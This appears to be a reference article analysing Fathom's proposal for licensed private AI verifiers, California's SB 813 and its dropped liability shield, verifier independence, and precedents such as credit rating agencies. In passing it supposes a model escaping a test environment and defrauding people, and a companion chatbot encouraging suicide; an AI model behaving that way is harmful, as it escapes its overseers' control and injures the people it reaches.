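# Criticism of Fathom's proposals for private AI governance and a liability safe harbor

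## What Fathom proposed and what California enacted

Fathom is a US nonprofit that wants governments to hand much of the checking of AI systems to licensed private organizations, called verifiers. Under its plan, which it first called private AI governance, an AI developer could ask a verifier to examine its product. A developer that passed would get a public mark of approval and some protection in court. Critics object that this protection would weaken injured people's right to sue, that verifiers would depend on the companies they check, and that adequate standards, and bodies competent to set them, do not yet exist. The plan's main test has been in California, where Fathom sponsored a bill, SB 813. The bill had a broad liability shield in 2025, but no longer had one when it became law in September 2026.

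Fathom's *Approach*, a statement on its website, describes the group as a charity funded by philanthropists that takes no corporate donations, including from the leading AI labs. But Fathom was also a potential verifier. According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify for that role.

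### The model, step by step

In its current form the scheme runs like this:

1. A government, state or federal, sets the outcomes it wants on matters such as safety, privacy, security and accuracy.
2. It licenses private verifiers that are independent of the AI industry and have the expertise for the work. It licenses several, so that they compete.
3. A company that wants certification goes to a verifier. The verifier develops technical criteria for judging whether the company has met the government's outcomes, and collects the information it needs from the company.
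4. A product that passes earns a seal of approval and, if the legislature chooses to offer it, legal protection.
5. The verifier can withdraw a certificate, which ends the protection, and the government can withdraw a verifier's license.

Fathom set out the plan in 2025, in a paper by its co-founder Andrew Freedman. In that version, the process began with a state attorney general licensing "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), which would certify companies' compliance with best practices. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, which Fathom published while Congress was debating a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, added a first step in which government sets goals. It also called the organizations independent verification organizations (IVOs), the name still in use.

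The fourth step involves tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the harm, even without a contract. Such claims usually allege negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee staff explained that these lawsuits let victims recover their losses, and that the threat of being sued gives everyone else a reason to be careful beforehand.

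A safe harbor spares a party some or all of this liability if it meets stated conditions. One form is an affirmative defense, which defeats the claim once the defendant proves it, even if the plaintiff's case is otherwise sound. Here the defendant would only have to prove that it held a certificate. Under a rebuttable presumption, which is weaker, the court must accept that the developer was careful until the other side produces evidence to the contrary. Fathom asked for an affirmative defense in 2025 but now speaks of a presumption, or of "evidentiary support in litigation".

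### The case for private verifiers

Fathom's main argument is that AI changes faster than legislatures can write rules, so any technical requirement in a statute risks being out of date before it takes effect, whereas a private verifier can revise its criteria as the technology changes. Fathom also argues that most government regulators lack the technical capacity to deal with AI's complexity, and that companies left to themselves have too little reason to put the public's interests first. It worries that if each state writes its own rules, large companies could afford to comply but small ones could not. Under its scheme, states could recognize each other's standards, much as they do with driver's licenses. Its precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the private company that tested and certified consumer products in the twentieth century.

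Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom but wrote in his own name, made a fuller case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that a single AI agency would become a chokepoint. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies all stand to lose business to AI and could lobby the agency to slow it down. AI companies could lobby it too. Ball stressed that regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees rather than the public, need not involve corruption, since a regulator tends to defer to companies that know far more than it does. He proposed competition among several private regulators, reasoning that people rarely entrust anything else of comparable value to a monopoly.

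Some of these arguments are more persuasive than others. Ball gives a good example of government failing to pay for work it claims to want. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips has support from both parties but lacks the money to do the job properly. Ball is more careful than Fathom about expertise. He concedes in a footnote that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired able people, so he leaves hiring off his list of government's particular weaknesses.

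### Where the idea came from

The design is several years older than Fathom. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, called it a regulatory market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). They started from the gap between corporate and government resources. In 2017, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the entire budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. They reasoned that if companies could make money by inventing better ways to regulate, some of the engineers and capital now building AI would go into overseeing it.

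In Clark and Hadfield's version, government would set a measurable outcome, such as a ceiling on accident rates for self-driving cars. It would license several private regulators, then test whether the companies under each one achieved that outcome. Companies would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but they could choose one based on cost and efficiency and switch if they found a better one. Clark and Hadfield thought a voluntary phase might come first, but wrote that private regulation of AI should not stay "entirely voluntary". Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) kept the requirement to buy.

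Ball credits the pair as a main inspiration but drops the obligation to join, letting developers opt in. To give them a reason to do so, he proposes a safe harbor from tort claims over other people's misuse of a model. A developer would stay liable for harm from its own use of the model, and would lose the protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

The liability shield, the most disputed part of the proposal, exists because the scheme is voluntary. Companies need an incentive to join, whereas a government that compelled them to submit to a regulator would not need to reward them for it.

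### SB 813, from shield to framework

State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced SB 813 in February 2025 with Fathom as its sponsor, the California term for the outside group behind a bill. The March 26 text closely followed Fathom's first paper. The attorney general would designate MROs for three-year terms, judging each on a plan that the applicant had written and the attorney general could not modify. A certificate from an MRO would give an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. This protection was broader than the one Ball had proposed and the one in Fathom's paper, which excluded recklessness and gross negligence.

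At the bill's first hearing, on April 29, the Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 10–0 after McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. The Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) lists no further action until January 5, 2026, when McNerney amended the bill again. The full Senate passed it 31–7 three weeks later.

By June the bill had a different focus and no longer included the liability presumption. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a July 1 hearing, describes a seven-member state commission that would write two tiers of standards, one for compliance with existing law and a more demanding one for IVOs to apply. Webster (2026) reported in *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* that McNerney had also partnered with Assemblymember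 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors.

The two staff analyses list the organizations that took a formal position, and the lists had changed a good deal in fourteen months.

| Group | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | No organizations listed | Support: Alliance for Secure AI, Transparency Coalition.ai. Support if amended: Encode, Secure AI Project |
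| Consumer, child-safety and tort groups | Oppose: Consumer Attorneys of California, California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, Children's Advocacy Institute, Tech Equity Action | Support: Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Oakland Privacy. None of the 2025 opponents listed |
| Industry | Oppose: California Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress, TechNet | Oppose: TechNet, Valley Industry and Commerce Association. Oppose unless amended: California Chamber of Commerce |
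| Others | Support: Fathom (sponsor), 21 individuals | Support: Fathom (sponsor), Eticas, Little Hoover Commission, Meridian Governance, Omidyar Network, 4 academics |

The four consumer and tort groups that fought the bill in 2025 are missing from the 2026 list. They had asked for the removal of the liability shield, and once it was gone they may have had no reason to keep writing letters, so their absence does not show that they supported the bill. The trade associations opposed the bill both with and without the shield, so the offer of legal protection did not win their support. TechNet argued both times that California should join wider standards-setting efforts rather than build its own framework. The Chamber of Commerce doubted the technical expertise of the body that would be in charge, which was the attorney general's office in 2025 and the seven-member commission in 2026.

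The Assembly amended the bill three more times in August and passed it on August 30 by 67 votes to 6. The Senate agreed the same day with no votes against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 together on September 9.

### What the law requires

The final statute, Chapter 179, requires less than the July version did. It drops the commission and the two tiers of standards. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish what an auditor has to show to be designated an IVO, covering its expertise, methods and independence, and must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must draw on existing standards where it can. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report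 the groups' findings to the Legislature. Each IVO must file a yearly report on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that bear on its independence.

The statute imposes no new duties on developers and expressly leaves them free to build, deploy and operate AI systems without ever engaging an IVO. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading about SB 813. Developers who volunteer get little in return. The statute provides for no certificate or seal, and the agency must state on its website that publishing criteria does not endorse any AI system. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

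Of Fathom's five steps, California adopted the licensing of verifiers and voluntary participation. It set no safety outcomes for AI products, and it reduced the legal protection to a piece of evidence. Ball's reasoning implies that few developers will participate. The Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested in 2025, however, that the trust a certificate creates among customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive, and Ball also thought reputation could matter greatly to companies selling to regulated industries. Nobody will be able to test this before 2028. The delay also somewhat weakens the argument from speed, because even if verifiers move quickly once they exist, nearly three years will have passed between the bill's introduction and the deadline for the first criteria.

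AB 1405 is stricter, but only for auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that assesses the internal controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can remove violators.

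### Other states and Congress

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called SB 813 the first law of its kind in the nation, though Connecticut also has some claim to being the first. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Connecticut enacted a pilot program in May 2026 that lets the state approve up to five IVOs, and that companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful there. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would have the attorney general issue voluntary IVO licenses.

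The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would make large developers of the most advanced models hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July, would require an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Illinois has gone furthest in enacted law. It now requires annual independent audits of major developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), though Kalkar and colleagues find no authority in the Illinois law to designate the auditors. In making outside review compulsory, all three are closer to what Clark and Hadfield had in mind than to anything Fathom has proposed in California.

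## Whether certification should protect developers from lawsuits

The consumer and tort groups that opposed SB 813 in 2025 objected to its liability shield, the reward for joining Fathom's voluntary scheme. They argued that the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful, that lawsuits compensate injured people, and that no verifier can foresee every way an AI system will hurt someone. If they are right, a certified company has less reason to keep looking for dangers, and anyone injured by a danger the verifier missed bears the cost.

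### The case against the shield

In April 2025, staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee argued against the protection from lawsuits that SB 813 would give certified developers. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, and the staff saw no clear reason to treat AI companies differently. A developer that could face a negligence suit has a financial reason to test its product and monitor it after release. If a certificate blocked such suits, the staff wrote, the developer would have little reason to do more than the certificate required. They compared the bill with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for safety practice, and the staff thought SB 813 set a maximum instead.

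The March 2025 clause also protected more than developers. The defense depended on whether the AI system had a certificate at the time of the injury, not on who the defendant was, so the staff read it as covering companies that deploy a certified system, and even end users. In their example, a company buys certified self-driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not hold the fleet operator or the developer liable, and the bill's only penalty would be that the verifier could lose its designation. Because only intentional misconduct would defeat the defense, the staff thought companies would have an incentive not to examine the AI they deployed, in case they learned something that made a later injury look intentional.

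The staff's other example was a companion chatbot, a program that acts as a friend or partner. If a certified chatbot encouraged users to kill themselves, the defense would limit the ability of a victim's family to sue. Another bill then pending in the Senate, SB 243, would have given families a right to bring such a claim, but the certificate would have overridden that right.

The staff's fleet example would make their point better if the operator should have noticed the faults but didn't, because that clearly isn't intentional. A court might decide that knowingly sending out cars with serious faults was intentional misconduct, in which case the company would lose its defense.

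The staff also gave little weight to decertification. The bill required verifiers to withdraw certificates from systems that stopped meeting their requirements, and each verifier's plan had to specify which updates would need a new certificate. A developer that stopped taking care would risk losing its protection, but only if the verifier acted in time. In a joint letter, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. They argued that the developer would keep its defense even if the verifier had begun decertification and the attorney general had taken steps against the verifier, because the certificate was still in force when the plane crashed. The groups wanted legislators to delete the shield and require AI developers to submit to regulation,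 as makers of other dangerous products must.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers with an obvious interest in keeping lawsuits available, objected that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards. If a verifier's standards were good, a developer could cite them in court to argue that it had met its duty, without needing a new defense. If the standards were poor, the shield would excuse conduct that a court should be free to condemn. The objection is strong for anyone who trusts courts to judge reasonable care.

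### Ball's narrower safe harbor

Ball does not trust them to, at least for the development of the most advanced AI. He also doubts that lawsuits work well in general. By the estimates he cites, only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. Nearly all cases end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce few rulings that could guide other companies. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else is more at fault. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a company's use of Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target for a lawsuit, however small its share of the blame.

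Ball mainly objects to making developers pay for harm their customers cause. He compares AI developers to phone companies, which do not compensate victims of telephone fraud, and power companies, which nobody sues because a criminal used electricity. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that a developer could foresee almost any harm, and so might be liable for almost anything. He accepts that tort law is appropriate for most injuries from the everyday use of AI. He also thinks a developer should face a lawsuit if its model escapes a test environment and starts defrauding people.

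The comparison with phone companies is only partly convincing, because a model, unlike a phone line, can refuse a request. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a frontier model's developer could take primary responsibility. If nobody else can do that work, there is a case for holding the developer liable for doing it badly.

Still, Ball's safe harbor covers only other people's misuse of a system, so it is much narrower than the March 2025 clause, which would also have covered faults in the system itself. His plan also excludes self-driving cars and would not affect claims based on statutes such as SB 243. The committee staff's two examples are therefore good objections to the bill but not to the paper that helped inspire it.

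Ball offers legislators two ways to weaken the protection further. They could limit it to incidents below a cap, such as $500 million in property damage or a set number of deaths. Above the cap, a developer would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. He admits that someone would have to estimate the damage before trial. Legislators could instead replace the safe harbor with a presumption that applied to all tort claims, though he expects that some companies would then decline to join.

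### One injury under four rules

Suppose a company sells a certified AI system that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. An update introduces an error. Users report strange doses, but the company carelessly leaves their messages unread for three weeks, and during that time a patient takes the wrong dose and nearly dies. The company never meant to hurt anyone. No court has applied SB 813's liability clauses, so the outcomes below are inferences from their wording and from general California law.

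| Rule | Effect of certification | The patient's negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense (March 2025) | Defeats the claim unless the misconduct was intentional | She loses, even if she can prove the company ignored the warnings |
| Rebuttable presumption of due care (April 2025) | The court assumes the company was careful until she offers evidence to the contrary | She produces the unread messages, and the jury decides |
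| Relevant but not conclusive evidence (as enacted) | The audit counts as one piece of evidence | The jury weighs the audit against the unread messages |
| No special rule | The company may still argue that certification shows it was careful | The jury weighs the same evidence |

Only the affirmative defense changes the result. The presumption adds little, because anyone who sues for negligence in California has to prove it anyway. The state's Evidence Code recognizes two kinds of rebuttable presumption. One kind, under sections 603 and 604, affects only the burden of producing evidence. Once the other side offers evidence that could support the opposite finding, the jury decides the question as if there were no presumption. The other kind, under sections 605 and 606, serves some wider public policy and requires the other side to prove the presumed fact untrue.

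The April 2025 amendment let a plaintiff overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, which seems to be the weaker kind of presumption. But even the stronger kind would change little for the patient, who has to bring evidence of carelessness and persuade a jury whether or not the developer has a certificate.

The presumption could still help a developer in limited ways. A certificate from a state-approved body might impress a jury, or persuade a patient with weak evidence to settle for less. The presumption could also matter where the law would otherwise help the plaintiff. California, for instance, presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. The amendment did not explain what a court should do if both that presumption and the presumption of due care applied.

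The presumption that the company took due care would also not have affected strict product liability claims, because a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product however careful it was. The affirmative defense would have blocked these claims too, because it applied to any claim for personal injury or property damage. Even without that defense, the patient could not count on winning under strict liability, since courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product.

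Whichever rule applied, the company could not argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, because California's *AB 316* (2025) bars that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system.

### The replies from Freedman and Hadfield

Freedman and Hadfield defended the bill in *Private Governance*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, after the presumption had replaced the affirmative defense. The host asked how much the bill would limit people's ability to sue. Freedman replied that "literally no one knows", because courts have barely begun to decide who is liable for what AI does. He expected liability to grow as AI systems act more on their own, and pointed to a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI that had survived a motion to dismiss. He said that tort law has a lot of "potential energy" but that its effects are still theoretical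 and perhaps 10 or 15 years away, whereas certification would get developers to think about safety today.

That is a good reason to add certification to tort law, but a weaker reason to limit tort law. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because protection from lawsuits is not much of a reward if lawsuits are too remote to influence developers. Freedman would presumably answer that developers can see the liability coming and will want to prepare for it. But then the prospect of liability already has some of the influence on them that the bill's critics say it has.

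Both guests stressed that people could still sue under the presumption. Freedman called it "fairly light touch" and said that evidence of negligence could counteract it at trial. Hadfield pointed out that people can sue over drugs that federal regulators have approved and cars that meet federal standards, and that courts take such compliance into account. Where government has barred lawsuits, as it did for vaccine injuries and for victims of the September 11 attacks, it has set up a fund to compensate people instead. She did not think SB 813 was anything like those measures.

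This is a fair description of the amended bill, but the March version barred negligence claims over certified systems and offered no fund in return.

Freedman also disagreed with the critics about the law's aim. He worried that sympathy for a particular victim could distract from the overall goal of fewer victims, and he wanted to reward developers who could prove they were harming fewer people. Hadfield added that litigation comes late, costs a lot and is out of many people's reach. She would rather establish in advance what reasonable care requires and have an approved body check that companies are taking it.

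A lower injury rate would not pay the insulin patient's hospital bill, even though almost everyone would prefer prevention to compensation. The claim that certification would lower the rate is also still a prediction. Hadfield described the model as novel and said that no industry had a full-scale version of it.

The two sides were closer on very large harms. The host doubted that any liability scheme could cope with something like an engineered pandemic. Freedman agreed and said that an exclusion for harms above a certain size was "one of the amendments that we would love to see" in SB 813.

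### How the protection disappeared from SB 813

The April 2025 amendment replaced the defense with a presumption and limited the protection to developers, so the fleet operator in the committee staff's example would have lost its protection entirely. The January 2026 draft contained no presumption, according to CalMatters' record of the bill's versions, and later drafts did not restore it. Under the June draft, however, failing to meet one of the new state standards would not, on its own, make anyone liable, according to staff of the Assembly privacy committee.

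By late August the bill also had a clause making an audit relevant evidence in court, and the objections now came from industry. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote to McNerney that companies might feel obliged to buy "voluntary" audits to defend themselves in future lawsuits. It also objected that the bill left unclear who would identify the applicable standards, and how. It asked for a guarantee that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence.

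The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, only partly meets that request. It keeps the rule that failing to meet a standard does not alone create liability, but it does not address companies that never had an audit, so a plaintiff's lawyer could try asking a jury why a company didn't get one. The clause also makes it relevant that someone audited the system in line with an identified standard, whether or not the system did well, and the auditor need not be an IVO. A critical audit might therefore help the insulin patient as much as a favorable one would help the company. California's approach is close to the Consumer Attorneys' 2025 recommendation to let courts weigh compliance with standards alongside everything else.

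### Connecticut and Ohio

Connecticut made a similar choice in the pilot program that Kalkar and colleagues describe, where a passing result can serve as supporting evidence in a civil case. The program will test whether outside verifiers can ensure compliance with the state's AI and data privacy laws, according to a summary by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). BABL AI reports that it begins on July 1, 2027.

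The same Connecticut act does create a presumption of reasonable care, but a developer earns it by complying with the act itself, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation*. The firm adds that only the attorney general enforces most of the act and that it gives individuals no new right to sue. The presumption therefore probably matters more in state enforcement than in an injured person's lawsuit.

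Ohio's bill would protect companies far more than the presumption that California dropped, although it uses the same term. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* contains a presumption "against liability", rather than merely of due care, so its wording would also cover strict liability claims. It would protect companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. To overcome the presumption, an injured person would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one of more likely than not. That evidence would have to show that the defendant committed one of six listed kinds of misconduct and that this caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, misleading the verifier, failing to tell it about newly identified risks and failing to make corrections it ordered, but not ordinary negligence.

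The insulin patient's case could then depend on the company's dealings with its verifier, and proof that the company was careless would not be enough. If the verifier required the company to pass on reports of strange doses and the company did not, she might win. If the company passed them on promptly but was slow to fix the error, she would probably lose, unless the delay broke a promise to the verifier or one of the verifier's conditions.

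One limit in H.B. 628 partly answers the objection about unforeseen dangers. The presumption applies only to a risk that the state licensed the verifier to check and that the verifier did check for that system. If nobody examined the risk that caused an injury, the ordinary rules apply. The duty to report new risks also gives companies a reason to stay honest after certification, though a company that never looks for new risks will have none to report. Much would depend on how closely each verifier required companies to monitor their systems. The bill has no cap on the size of the harm, despite what Freedman said about SB 813. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few civil cases in the near term.

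Fathom supports the Ohio bill. The hearing record in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists Lauren Wilson of Fathom as a witness in favor on March 11, 2026. By then Fathom's own California bill had no presumption, and Fathom was still sponsoring it in July. Fathom evidently still wants a presumption where a legislature will grant one, but will back a bill without it. Its support for the Ohio version is hard to reconcile with Freedman's defense of the California version. He had reassured listeners that a plaintiff could overcome the certificate by proving negligence, which would not be enough in Ohio.

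## Whether verifiers can be independent of the companies they check

Each of these liability rules gives some weight to a verifier's opinion, but critics doubt that the opinion would deserve it, because the developer would choose and pay the verifier. A verifier that refused certificates would lose clients to more lenient rivals, so competition would reward leniency unless government stopped it. A liability shield strengthens this incentive because it makes a lenient certificate worth more to developers.

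### Why a verifier might go easy on its clients

A hypothetical verifier has five clients that each pay $2 million a year. Its annual costs are $7 million, so it makes a profit of $3 million. If it refuses to certify one client and that client leaves, it still makes $1 million. If it refuses two and both leave, it loses $1 million a year and, without savings or a donor, soon becomes insolvent. Even if nobody offers a bribe, the verifier's managers know before they test anything that they can afford to fail only one of the five clients.

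Banning fees that depend on the result would not help much here. The two refused clients would still pay in full for the year they failed, but the verifier would lose their fees in every later year.

The example assumes that refused clients leave. They might stay and fix their systems if every other verifier were just as strict, or if their customers trusted a strict verifier's certificate more. Fathom expects competition to help. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom's summary of a workshop it held in Paris in February 2026, claims that competition among IVOs "drives a race to the top on evaluations."

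Freedman and Hadfield described on The Cognitive Revolution how verifiers might stay independent of the companies they check. Each verifier would have to keep showing the government that the systems it certified did less harm than others. A verifier with a better method would have reason to tell the government about it and to expose rivals that cut corners. This is plausible for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for a regulator to compare two verifiers' clients, but much less so for bioweapons, because a strict verifier and a lax one could both report no attacks for years.

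Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in April 2025 that private certification could create a "race to the bottom," and found little in the March 2025 text of SB 813 to prevent one. The bill required the attorney general to consider whether a prospective verifier was independent of the AI industry, but it set no threshold for independence and listed no factors to weigh. Each applicant would audit its own board, funding and civil-society representation and submit the results. Beyond that audit and a yearly report, the bill gave the attorney general no particular way to monitor a verifier.

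CITED and its two allies added that the attorney general could revoke a designation only for serious failings. A verifier could keep its designation even if it misled the state in ways that were not "material" or certified systems that repeatedly caused less than "significant" harm. The bill also required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO, apparently even if no applicant met the minimum requirements. With so few likely candidates, this would also have weakened the threat of revocation, since the attorney general could not remove the last verifier without finding another.

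### Fathom as sponsor and candidate

Fathom, the bill's sponsor, saw itself as one of the few likely candidates to become verifiers. The three groups opposing the bill wondered whether anyone in the country, except perhaps Fathom, could meet the requirements. An organization that helps write the entry rules for a market it may join has a conflict of interest, even if its motives are good.

When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked whether Fathom saw itself as a future private regulator, Freedman neither confirmed it nor ruled it out. He said Fathom wanted to show "proofs of concept" and was giving small grants to technical partners. He added that it would remain a nonprofit and had no plan to profit as a shareholder. Fathom's June 2026 article *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for a growing ecosystem of IVOs without stating whether Fathom would apply to be one. The enacted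 California law would not prevent Fathom from becoming an IVO if it could show the necessary expertise.

Fathom's refusal of corporate donations doesn't resolve this, because a verifier's fees are not donations. Still, a verifier with philanthropic backing could refuse a client and survive, while the verifier in the invented example could not do so for long. The grants raise a separate difficulty because, if some recipients become verifiers, Fathom will be lobbying for a market in which organizations it has funded compete.

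### The credit rating agencies

Critics usually point to the precedent of credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Since the early 1970s, the companies that issue bonds have paid most of the agencies' fees. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top grades to thousands of mortgage securities that later collapsed. The podcast's host, who had worked briefly in finance in the years before the crash, asked how verifiers would avoid becoming as worthless as the agencies.

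Hadfield replied that government had created the demand for ratings, immunized the rating agencies from liability, and failed to oversee how well they rated. In her model, overseeing the private regulators would be the government's main task.

The history mostly supports Hadfield up to 2007. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to rely on approved credit rating agencies' ratings in its own rules in 1975. It had no statutory system for registering and examining the agencies until 2007, when a 2006 law took effect. By then they had rated most of the bad mortgage securities. Even that law barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings. Hadfield somewhat overstates the agencies' immunity. An SEC rule exempted them from one important kind of securities claim, and courts often treated ratings as opinions that the First Amendment protects. But Standard & Poor's paid $1.375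 billion in 2015 to settle federal and state claims over its mortgage ratings.

The reforms that followed the crisis are less encouraging for her argument. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to examine every agency each year and repealed the agencies' exemption from securities claims. The agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings in the offering documents for new asset-backed bonds. SEC rules required the documents to include ratings, so sales of the bonds stalled, and the SEC waived the requirement within days. The Senate had also voted 64–35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would assign agencies to rate such securities. The final act ordered a study of the idea instead, and issuers still choose and pay their agencies.

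Competition did not make the credit rating agencies stricter either. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two leaders, the leaders' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default.

Hadfield is therefore right that the agencies failed without proper oversight. But Congress later added that oversight and left the conflict of interest in place, so the agencies' record since then can't show that oversight is enough to fix it.

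### An experiment with pollution auditors

Better evidence on the conflict itself comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. The state certified the auditors, but each factory chose and paid its own. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan moved 233 of 473 factories, chosen at random, to a different system for two years. Each of the 233 got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians checked the auditors' work with fresh measurements at a random sample of sites, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

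Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

The researchers changed several things at once, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and central payment and how much from the repeat measurements and bonuses. The system would also be hard to copy for AI. Gujarat's audits were compulsory, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme could withdraw if it was assigned a strict verifier. Checking a verifier's work would also be harder, because no test of an AI model's safety is as simple as measuring a smokestack's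 emissions again.

Still, the Gujarat system would solve the hypothetical verifier's problem as long as clients could not leave, because the verifier would earn $10 million whether it failed one client or all five.

### Fathom's safeguards and the question of who pays

Freedman wanted government to examine verifiers' finances closely, to make sure that AI labs had not provided a verifier's seed money and that the verifier could refuse certificates and still survive. His example of trouble was a verifier that had to certify four out of five labs to stay open, as the one in the invented figures does. He also wanted government to be able to revoke licenses very quickly and to have enough public money to investigate complaints. Ideally, several states or countries would license the same verifiers, so that if one withdrew its approval, the others would take a closer look.

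These are sensible precautions, but a verifier will struggle to follow the second one if its income comes from its clients. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a verifier that specializes in them will depend heavily on each client. The cross-checking between governments is also some way off, since neither Connecticut nor California has its program running yet.

Neither guest proposed that anyone other than the developer should choose or pay the verifier. Hadfield wanted companies to fund verifiers. Nonprofits that test models for the labs had told her they were short of resources, and she saw attracting investment as one of the best reasons to create the market.

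In June 2026, Fathom compared three proposals and called OpenAI's the weakest at separating the builder of a system from its tester, because developers would hire their own auditor. This criticism is awkward for Fathom because the developer also chooses and pays the evaluator in the version of Fathom's model that Hadfield described. Fathom preferred evaluators with a government license and rules to protect their financial independence, but it did not explain who would choose or pay them in its own model. The license is still a real difference, since OpenAI's auditors would not have one to lose.

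In the same article, Fathom conceded that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification, which it now favors for catastrophic risks. It also left open whether there should be only one IVO. Fathom has thus moved far from the race to the top it described after its Paris workshop, and has accepted much of the critics' case about the most dangerous systems.

Anthropic's proposal comes closer to the Gujarat system. According to staff of the Assembly privacy committee, Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that government should fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that none depended on any one developer. This could be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to a model, to investigate an incident involving OpenAI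 and the AI platform Hugging Face. That figure excludes salaries, and OpenAI supplied the credits free. Without them, even an evaluator with no wish to please OpenAI would have had to find the money elsewhere or do a smaller investigation.

### The rules in California and Congress

In April 2025 McNerney agreed that SB 813 would require the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules, with reporting on verifiers' directors, donors and certification income. The enacted law, according to the text on GovBuddy, allows an IVO to accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses but prohibits payments that depend on the result.

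The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), leaves most of its independence rules to the Commerce Department. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

| Question | SB 813, April 2025 amendments | SB 813 as enacted | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
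| What limits apply to fees? | Verifiers disclose their certification income | Market rates only, never tied to the result | None in the bill for IVOs, though regulations could add some |
| Independent of whom? | The AI industry | The company being assessed | The AI industry |
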